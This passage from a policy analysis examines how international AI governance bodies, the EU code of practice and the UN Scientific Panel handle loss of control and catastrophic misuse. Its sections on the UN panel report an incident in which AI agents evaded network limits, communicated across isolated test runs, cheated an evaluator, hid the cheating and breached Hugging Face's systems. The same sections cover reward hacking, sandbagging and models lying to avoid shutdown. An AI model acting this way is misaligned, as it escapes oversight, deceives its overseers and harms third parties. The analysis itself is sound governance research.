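The members had practical reasons for this. New evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and the guide refers readers to advice that other organisations have already published on agents and uplift studies. The Network may also cover the missing types later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that agentic capabilities would receive particular attention next. That could bring the Network closer to addressing loss of control, but a guide to agents could equally focus on how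 well they perform ordinary tasks, such as booking flights.

The guide warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score rather than what they want to know. The same could happen to the Network's programme, because ten governments can readily agree on how to score a benchmark, while an uplift study requires human volunteers, specialists and decisions about who may see the results.

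### Work that stays at home

Individual institutes do more on severe risks than the Network does. The American taskforce was set up to cover almost all forms of catastrophic misuse. Britain's institute publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report* covering chemical and biological capabilities and models' ability to copy themselves. The Network does not require its members to share results from these national programmes.

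There is a good argument for keeping some of this work within individual institutes, because a test that shows how a model helps with a pathogen may itself be useful to an attacker. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper for the Network from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, presents the Canadian institute's case for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods. According to UK AISI's summary, it also argues for withholding sensitive details such as weapons-related datasets. Members could still compare what they test for and how worried they are without exchanging those datasets.

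Secrecy is a less convincing reason for leaving out loss of control, because a test of whether an agent respects its limits need not contain anything dangerous. Members can also work on agents in smaller groups. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which two members, Korea and Singapore, tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office tasks. They could have used the same arrangement to study agents that evade monitoring.

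Others have begun to apply the Network's methods to severe risks, which the governments' own network had not done. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cites the second joint test in a discussion of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. This supports the view that basic work on methods proves useful later.

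The Network does slightly better on the four checks for misuse than for loss of control. Its mandate "partly" covers both because its mission statement is about safety, though its recent publications hardly reflect that. The members may take up either risk but don't have to. They have done some work on cyber misuse but none that is mainly about loss of control. Their findings reach governments directly, since the members are government bodies, but no government has to respond.

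If an agent escaped into a foreign company's systems, the institutes would be among the best equipped to investigate. The developer's home institute might learn of the escape early and could call its counterpart abroad, but the Network has not announced any requirement that members tell one another about incidents. After the real escape at OpenAI, NIST launched a programme to test models on questions they could not have seen in training. The programme will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In the weapon case, the American taskforce might know what a model could do while officials in the country under attack did not.

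The OECD's experts thus reasonably expected the institutes to work on severe risks, but the institutes mostly did so individually. The Network's members seem to have left this work, in turn, to their own national programmes. This explanation fits the record better than the age of the mandate, since the Network is newer than the Bletchley declaration. Members may also have deliberately avoided joint work on these risks, given the change of name and the American statement, though none is on record as opposing it for either risk.

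### What the scientists put on their list

A separate project in Singapore shows that the gap isn't due to a lack of ideas. In April 2025 Singapore brought researchers together to agree on what AI safety research should cover. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of that meeting and already had a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. The researchers met again in May 2026, and in July they published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included staff of the British, Korean and Japanese institutes and the EU's AI Office, and Chinese scientists, whose government has no seat in the Network.

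The new edition keeps the section on loss of control and treats the subject as more urgent. Its contributors write that AI behaviour that undermines control is now a major practical problem for safety testing. They call for evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested and may hide its abilities or aims. For biological and chemical weapons, they want uplift studies, limits on acceptable risk, filters that keep dangerous material out of training data, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

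This list is more useful than anything the Network has agreed on, but nobody has to carry it out. The contributors took part as individuals and state that their text is "not a policy document". The list can help a foundation or ministry decide what to fund. But if no funder chooses uplift studies, no group has failed in its duty and no committee has to ask why. The organisers can list the studies again at a third meeting of scientists.

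Lee Wan Sie and Vanessa Wilfred of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority contributed to the Network's test of agents and helped produce the 2026 consensus. The consensus, published in July, included uplift studies among its priorities. That same month, the Network published a guide that left out uplift studies.

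## The European Union's code of practice, divided by risk

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Four working groups drafted the code, and three of them dealt only with systemic risk. Its safety and security chapter includes uplift studies among the tests that developers can use. The Network left these studies out of its guide a year later, in 2026.

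In EU law, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase more loosely. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The code describes one way to meet that duty. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty still applies to companies that don't sign.

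### Three groups out of four

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, chose independent experts without financial interests in the field to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission. They came from AI companies, other industries, universities and civil society. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the groups and their chairs:

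| Group | Subject | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert |
| 2 | Assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald |
| 3 | Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio |
| 4 | Governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake |

The chairs received 427 submissions before they started work, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held separate workshops for model developers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

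The three groups on systemic risk divided their work by stage, so no group had sole responsibility for biological weapons or loss of control. For each risk on the list, one group worked out how to measure it, another how to reduce it, and the third who in a company should be accountable for it. Bengio had also taken part in GPAI and the OECD's AI Futures group, so the different result in Brussels is hard to explain by who was involved.

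### How loss of control stayed on the list

People argued in public about the list of risks because every risk on it would create work for developers. The first two drafts appeared on 14 November and 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The third followed in March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks late.

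| Version | Named systemic risks | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; discrimination; loss of control; automated AI research | A separate risk |
| Second draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Renamed, and combined with automated AI research |
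| Third draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; loss of control | Old name restored |
| Final text | The same four | Defined as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model" |

The final definition is very close to the one the UN's Scientific Panel adopted 14 months later.

Two organisations objected to the first draft's treatment of loss of control. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American digital rights group, called it "fuzzily conceptualised" and feared that work on it would divert resources from addressing more obvious harms. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) described it as "a speculative notion" without a clear definition or threat model. The company suspected that the drafters had favoured risks that the largest developers already covered in their safety policies. Smaller developers, which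 depend on shared and well-tested methods, would find such risks much harder to assess.

In the second draft, the chairs published the considerations behind their choice of risks. A risk should be sufficiently recognized in major international frameworks, developers should be able to assess it, and some should already have begun to. As examples of recognition, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names the G7's Hiroshima code, the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, an interim report by a UN advisory body, and the AI Futures group's report for the OECD. Non-binding papers thus helped decide what developers would have to test for in Europe. The chairs' notes on the changes do not explain why that draft renamed loss of control, though "oversight" may have sounded less speculative.

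After the old name returned, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) repeated the objection, calling loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It proposed moving the risk to a list of additional risks until the next review. The company had similar doubts about biological risk and manipulation, and accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough. In their published answers to common questions, the chairs cited research on loss of control and predicted that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. Hugging Face replied that most of this research came from companies that benefit when their models look powerful, and that small teams were increasingly building advanced models too. The chairs kept all four risks despite these objections.

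Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems. The incident badly weakens the claim that loss of control was implausible. It does not refute the complaint about methods, since the Scientific Panel also found that reliable methods were lacking.

Other critics thought the list too narrow. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) describe considerable tension during the drafting over whether fundamental rights deserved as much attention as extreme risks. They call the result a compromise, but note that the four named risks hardly touch on rights except under manipulation. Discrimination was a named risk in the first two drafts, but in the final text it is only an example that companies draw on when they look for further risks.

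### From a named risk to a report in Brussels

A company that signs the chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risk and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It then follows the steps in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) for each of its most advanced models.

First, the company identifies the risks by looking for anything in its model that could cause large-scale harm, using sources such as incident records and its own monitoring. The AI Office can also endorse information from the Network of AI safety institutes for this purpose, which would let the Network's findings directly influence companies' decisions. The company must always include the four named risks and write scenarios for how each could happen.

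Next, the company analyses each risk. It gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The suggested tests include red-teaming and uplift studies, and some testing must be open-ended to catch unexpected behaviour. The code requires risk models, which the Network still treated as an open question in February 2026.

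The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. One tier for biological risk might be the ability to guide a novice through work that normally requires an expert. The company adds a safety margin for errors in its tests, and it may develop, sell or use the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. These tiers deliver much of the work on thresholds that governments promised in Seoul, but each company still chooses its own tiers. *Global AI Governance Overview* finds that the guidance on turning such requirements into a working system is insufficient.

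If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it and repeat the assessment. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted users at first. It must also protect the model from theft, including theft by outsiders with the skills of about ten professional hackers and a budget of up to one million euros. The definition of insider threats covers AI models as well as disgruntled staff, so the company has to guard against a model copying itself out of secure storage.

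The company sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It also includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, so officials can judge the results themselves. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a replacement is about to appear. The company publishes only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

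The company may remove material from the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. This exception could matter most for biological and chemical weapons, because a developer's home government may classify the results that European officials need.

Companies must also name owners for these risks among their own staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text, contains a commitment on "systemic risk ownership". A company can meet it by making the executives who run research or products manage the risks those activities create, while an executive without such duties monitors them. In October 2026 the Commission published a legal analysis of this commitment with a checklist for companies, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). (GPAI in that title means general-purpose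 AI, not the partnership.)

### The AI Office's powers and staff

By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and none of the large Chinese developers signed. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing helps a company show compliance, but it is less clear how much. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a presumption that companies following the code comply with the Act, while the code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

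The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on sale when the duties began have an extra year to comply, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

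A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

The AI Office used them within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to developers of general-purpose models, a wider group than those with duties on systemic risk, so they don't show how strictly the AI Office will apply the safety chapter.

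Staffing is a more obvious weakness. The chairs of the three groups on systemic risk recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit when they finished the code. A year later, days before the new powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had also warned that within the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They expected hundreds of models to pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise or refine it so that a small staff would not have to read reports on models that pose no unusual danger.

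### An escape and a weapon under the Act

In the escape case, a signatory would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. It would explain the chain of events, update the report at least every four weeks, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The incident can also be grounds for other signatories to reassess similar models of their own, so an escape at one company could lead to checks across the industry. None of the other bodies has a mechanism like this.

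But the escape case starts in a test environment, so the exemption for testing before release, which Küsters applied to the OpenAI incident, could remove the duty to report. That reading is open to dispute, because Article 55 also mentions risks from a model's development, and signatories promise to report incidents throughout a model's life, though a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The EU was slow to hear of the OpenAI incident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as the code's chairs had recommended.

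The Act suits the weapon case better. The code's definition of a named risk includes lowering the barriers for people who want to build a biological weapon, and a signatory would have tested for it before release. The AI Office would already hold the results, and the Commission could order the company to restrict the model. The Commission could do much less about a model whose weights were already public, or one that its developer had never offered in Europe. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the mandate of the UN's Scientific Panel is similarly limited to civilian uses.

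### What the law supplied

The AI Office meets all four checks for both loss of control and catastrophic misuse. The code names both risks, and recitals to the Act had already mentioned misuse and problems of control in language close to that of the Bletchley declaration. The AI Office is permanent and must regularly review the code, though companies have the main duty to write reports. The safety chapter is a substantial piece of work on both risks, and the Commission can order action. The working groups could not have become owners of either risk because their task ended with the final text.

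The code is the clearest counterexample so far to the claim that nobody is responsible for the two risks. It also fits the idea that someone is more likely to be responsible for them when a body divides its work by risk, but the *International AI Safety Report* divides its subject in much the same way and no government has to respond to it. The law probably made the bigger difference. Because the Act already defined systemic risk, opponents of including loss of control had to argue about what belonged in that category, not whether it should exist. Without a regulator, the companies' reports would resemble those the OECD collects under the Hiroshima process, which nobody has to respond to. Without a statute, Meta would have had no further obligations after refusing to sign.

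GPAI, the OECD, the summits and the Network could adopt the EU's list of risks, definitions and reporting format, but they could not make companies report. Their members never gave them power over companies, and they cannot bar a developer that refuses from a market. The EU has these powers because its member states share a market and have agreed to common laws for it. Governments that won't accept binding rules on AI from one another are unlikely to give a world body similar power.

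The chairs hoped that the AI Office would use what it learns from companies to take a more active part in international work. The Network, to which the EU belongs, is an obvious place to start, but the Act's confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office can share with the other nine members.

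## The UN scientific panel and its seven domains

Since February 2026, the United Nations has had a Scientific Panel of 40 experts who assess AI for all its member governments. Unlike the European Commission, the UN cannot order a company to restrict a model. The panel divided its first report among seven themes, which makes it more like GPAI than like the groups that drafted the EU's code. In September 2026 it published a study entirely about losing control of AI agents, which was not among the studies it had announced in July.

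### Experts whom governments cannot direct

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Each year they must issue a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they may add thematic briefs on subjects of their choice. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

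The word "risks" covers loss of control and catastrophic misuse, but also bias, job losses and any other harm from civilian AI. The panel may study only civilian AI, and its task is to synthesise and analyse existing research, so it doesn't test models itself.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the 19 women and 21 men whom the Secretary-General recommended. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Balaraman Ravindran, who had led the New Delhi summit's group on safe and trusted AI, is also a member.

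Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments widely agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, and they also wanted to limit the role of the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates. They could not agree on detailed principles for the panel's work, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution and left the panel's working methods open.

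In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. No government can stop the AI panel from studying loss of control or require it to do so, whereas a single member could block such work in the integrated partnership's Plenary.

The panel also gives no policy advice. Several delegations asked about recommendations when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Bengio replied that recommendations would quickly politicise the panel and make it hard to stick to the evidence. He said that weighing values and choosing policies was a job for governments at the Global Dialogue.

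### Seven groups, and the four that Oxford proposed

The General Assembly let the panel establish working groups "as needed". Bengio said in June that the members had chosen seven themes together, looking for the most pressing subjects on which governments could cooperate. Each member then ranked the groups and joined the one that best suited their expertise. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over its content.

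The members knew this arrangement could leave gaps. To avoid "silos or overlap", they agreed unanimously that any member could read all the groups' drafts and attend their meetings. At a meeting in Madrid in April, they also formed an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each theme, to improve communication and catch tasks that nobody was doing. Any member could have recorded a disagreement at the end of the report, but none did. Ressa warned that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, and told governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

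Governments could have specified the panel's working groups in the resolution. Morse, Trager and Lall urged them to do so in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, an Oxford University paper from April 2025. The paper proposed four groups, covering AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts on the economy and society, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals. The first group would use a definition of risk that included both malicious use and loss of control, and could propose thresholds for judging them. The group on impacts would cover jobs, climate and privacy, so these topics would not compete with the severe risks for the same experts' time.

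Each group would publish a report and then an update six months later. A council of 40 governments would approve the panel's annual report and could change its wording by a two-thirds majority. If governments had adopted the whole plan, a standing group would have had a mandate covering both risks and a duty to report on them, and a body of governments would have had to consider the results. That comes close to ownership, although the council would not have had to act on the report it approved. Governments could also have used the council to weaken a passage on loss of control.

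The final resolution has neither the four groups nor the council. Nothing in Oweke's account suggests that anyone objected to a group on risks in particular. The negotiators had trouble agreeing on working methods of any kind, which is probably why they left the groups open.

### Where the two risks appear

In its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI groups its findings by theme and calls each theme a domain. The table shows what each domain's chapter contains on loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

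| Domain | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Not named; models that detect tests, and the need for rules on when agents must defer to people | Nothing |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Nothing | Nothing |
| Economic implications | Nothing | Nothing |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | An item in a list of alignment risks; the unsolved problem of keeping agents controllable | Cyber attacks on critical infrastructure; one sentence on biological threats |
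| Human rights, information and democracy | Nothing | Nothing |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Nothing | Nothing |
| Management, governance and reliability | Methods for keeping control "remain underdeveloped" | Malware made with open models |

Four of the seven chapters don't mention either risk. That omission is reasonable in the chapter on culture and children, but less so in the one on science and health, which praises automated laboratories without discussing who might misuse them. GPAI's drug discovery project and the OECD's list of benefits also didn't address misuse.

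The security chapter is the obvious place to cover both risks. It lists bias, deception by AI, sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) and, last, loss of control as the prominent alignment risks. The chapter gives this list twice but doesn't define loss of control or describe how it might happen. The working group also had to cover energy, water, minerals and electronic waste, and its paragraph on these is longer than its paragraph on alignment.

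The security group gave cyberattacks far more attention. A two-page case study describes how new models found software flaws that had survived decades of human review. The models helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before. On a test of agents' ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best success rate rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year. The panel points out that attackers could use the same skills. The case study mentions biological threats in part of one sentence, as an example of how the risks might extend beyond computers.

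The severe risks are more prominent in the report's second chapter, which combines evidence from different fields. Its section on agents begins with loss of control. The panel finds that the risk "grows significantly" as developers give systems more freedom to act, because current oversight can't reliably detect when a model is hiding its abilities or intentions. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the panel warns that more capable systems will be harder to control. An earlier section links loss of control to experiments in which models lied and cheated to avoid being shut down.

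The second chapter also covers misuse, in a comparison of open and closed models. Companies that keep a model's weights to themselves have the most power to prevent misuse, though the panel calls even this "currently insufficient". Developers who publish the weights have almost none. The panel deals with biological and chemical weapons most directly near the end of the report, in a list of questions that science can't yet answer. It writes that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

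The executive summary, by contrast, covers both risks in one paragraph about "catastrophic outcomes". The panel warns that AI may let novices do harm in fields including cybersecurity and biotechnology, that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. A minister who read only the summary would rank both risks among the panel's main concerns, but the security chapter lists loss of control after flattery.

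When a risk spans several themes, its coverage is likely to be scattered among them. But the panel also brought the pieces together in a chapter and a summary, which GPAI's four groups never did for these risks. Open meetings and a shared editorial group probably helped, as did a co-chair who had already led two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel's preliminary report cites that work for its account of alignment risks.

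### The panel's view of everyone else

The governance chapter assesses most of the international bodies that deal with AI. The panel wants developers, governments and scientists to have a place for structured discussion. It lists the existing ones, including the four summits, the standards organisations, the Network of AI safety institutes, the Frontier Model Forum and the OECD's partnership. (The report calls this last body the "general purpose AI partnership", apparently confusing two meanings of GPAI.) The panel concludes that each of these is "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and that governments need more sustained processes. It calls a UN platform "one promising option".

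The description fits the summits and the Network well. The panel was judging places for discussion, so it was fair to leave out the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers. But a UN platform might be just as thematic. The panel had just divided its own work into themes, and in June Bengio had told the General Assembly to expect "ad hoc thematic briefs".

The briefs announced in July were to cover the environment, child safety, and governance instruments and how well they work. Broader briefs might follow on AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. Neither loss of control nor catastrophic misuse was on the list, but the panel said the list was open and that it would respond to pressing issues as they arose.

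Governments had also made suggestions. In June the EU asked for briefs on nine subjects, including cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors, but not loss of control. India cautioned the panel against focusing only on risks and asked for equal attention to how developing countries could benefit. Russia came closest to raising loss of control by asking what would keep AI under human oversight when models help create their successors. A real case changed the order of work within three months.

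### The escape from OpenAI's tests

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI trained and tested AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the agents got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and no person directed the individual steps.

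The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI did not detect it for days, and the FBI became involved, according to *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a second AI-generated entry on the event in the OECD's incident monitor.

The known damage was limited. Scientific American reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". The company found no sign of changes to its public models but was still checking whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data. An expert interviewed by the magazine thought better planning could have limited the breach, but acknowledged that he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup.

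*On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, explains that the agents' weights also kept running on OpenAI's own computers while the agents acted on the internet. OpenAI could therefore shut them down once it understood what was happening, which it could not have done to an agent that had copied itself to servers elsewhere. The incident falls well short of the stricter definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, but it fits the panel's definition because nobody was constraining the agents for several days.

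### What the panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), presents the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel was more worried about how developers train agents. Training rewards an agent for scoring well, and the agent may learn to collect the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the scoring itself. The panel finds that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and conceal what they have done.

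Better models won't necessarily fix this, because a more capable agent is also better at finding loopholes and hiding its actions. The panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work against agents that can understand and plan around them. For the same reason, it doesn't find OpenAI's success in stopping the activity very reassuring.

In the brief, the panel separates what happened in the summer from what might happen later. It doesn't estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might occur, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable. The brief relies on disclosures by the two companies, a review by METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), and wider research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR agreed to a short review of specific questions, which is much less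 than a full investigation of the causes.

This case is relevant to the panel's point that no organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. A developer knows about its own near misses, a victim sees only what reached its systems, and a government learns what either of them chooses or has to report. The panel is no better placed, since it learned of this case from accounts the companies published and can't demand reports of others. Its finding is a strong argument for a body that collects incident reports in confidence from many countries, but the panel can't do this under its present mandate.

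The panel did not propose one either. It reviewed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and offered their methods as options for decision-makers. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering and safety, pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, but warned that these might not be enough for more capable agents. Such options can easily be read as recommendations. The UN's own news service announced that the panel had called for stronger safeguards, in a story that Global Issues republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

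The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also raises the possibility that AI safety now concerns the shared security of states as well as how companies are run. A photograph accompanying the article by Tucker and colleagues shows Bengio at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security two days after the launch. The Council can adopt decisions that bind every member state, but it doesn't have to respond to the panel's work.

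### Objections to the panel's work

Some critics think the panel focuses too much on machines and too little on the people who build them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the preliminary report's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that people design to pursue "human-defined objectives". The EU's AI Act dropped that phrase but kept the idea of design. The panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and doesn't mention designers. Salvaggio fears that governments will repeat this omission in their policies. He also suspects that warnings about enormously powerful AI serve as free advertising for the companies that sell it. Hugging Face had made a similar argument during the drafting of the EU's code.

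Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the brief, asking why the panel chose this incident over all others and treated it as a problem of agents. The panel can answer the charge that it ignored companies. In July it wrote that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill", and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to account for who has operational control. In September Lu called for safeguards covering both the AI and the system around it. The choice of incident is harder to defend, because the General Assembly set no criteria for choosing briefs, and the panel's promise to address pressing issues would justify almost any choice.

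Other objections concern money and employment. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and doubts that the panel can fully protect itself from their influence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reports close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The preliminary report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

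The panel replies that members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that its findings need no approval from the UN. Ressa told the General Assembly that disclosure is continuous and that access to drafts and meetings is strictly limited. These rules are sensible, but the resolution requires only donors' contributions, not members' disclosures, to be public, so outsiders have to trust the panel to manage conflicts well. The brief was unflattering to OpenAI, and it is unclear which way members' ties would bias the panel's work. An employee of a developer might want to play down an accident or, if Salvaggio is right, to play up the power of the technology.

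According to Oweke, the panel's quick briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and even the annual reports have far less time for review than the climate panel's reports, which take six or seven years. The September brief came out ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, as an "advance unedited version". The panel plans to post corrected versions and keep the earlier ones available. Bengio had defended working this way in June, when he told governments that firm evidence would always lag behind a technology that companies release without waiting for studies. A brief that took three years would be more reliable, but the agents it described would be long out of date. The panel also had to rely heavily on what two companies decided to disclose, which is a greater weakness and one that a longer review would not have fixed.

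### An event and its limits

Judged by the four checks, the panel has done more on loss of control than on misuse.

| | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mandate name the risk? | Partly | Partly |
| Must a standing group report on it? | Partly | Partly |
| Has work on it appeared? | Yes | Partly |
| Does a decision-maker receive the work? | Partly | Partly |

The brief accounts for the only "yes", and the panel very probably prioritised it because of the attack on Hugging Face. Its subject wasn't among those announced on 1 July, before the attack. The EU had asked for work on misuse by non-state actors, but there had been no comparable event of that kind, and the panel's first brief covered a different subject.

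The breach alone was not enough to prompt further work, since the OECD recorded it in a database and went no further. The Scientific Panel could do more because its members may issue a brief on any civilian subject without asking a government, and because one of its co-chairs had worked on loss of control for years. The division into seven domains made no difference, since a brief doesn't have to fit any of them.

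The incident led to a study, but it did not make any body responsible for the subject. The panel may turn next to the environment or child safety, and nobody can require it to return to agents. Its next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, and could again mention loss of control only as an item in a list. The General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during a review at the session that begins in 2027.

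The escape case has in effect already happened, and the panel handled it about as well as its mandate allows. The panel would have much less to work with in the weapon case, because companies and governments would have good reasons to keep the details secret. It synthesises existing research, so it couldn't assess unpublished details.

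## The UN Global Dialogue and its four themes

The Scientific Panel leaves policy choices to governments at the Global Dialogue, which met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Safe AI was one of its four themes, but the organisers combined it with making countries' rules compatible, and most speakers talked about compatibility instead of safety.

### Two days in Geneva

More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from an alliance of civil society groups. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. By either count, attendance was much wider than at the AI summits.

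The General Assembly created the Dialogue in the same resolution as the panel. The Dialogue is a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and it has no power to adopt rules. Ministers and other delegates gave statements in plenary, the panel presented its preliminary report, and participants then split into thematic discussions. A government and a non-governmental participant co-chaired each discussion.

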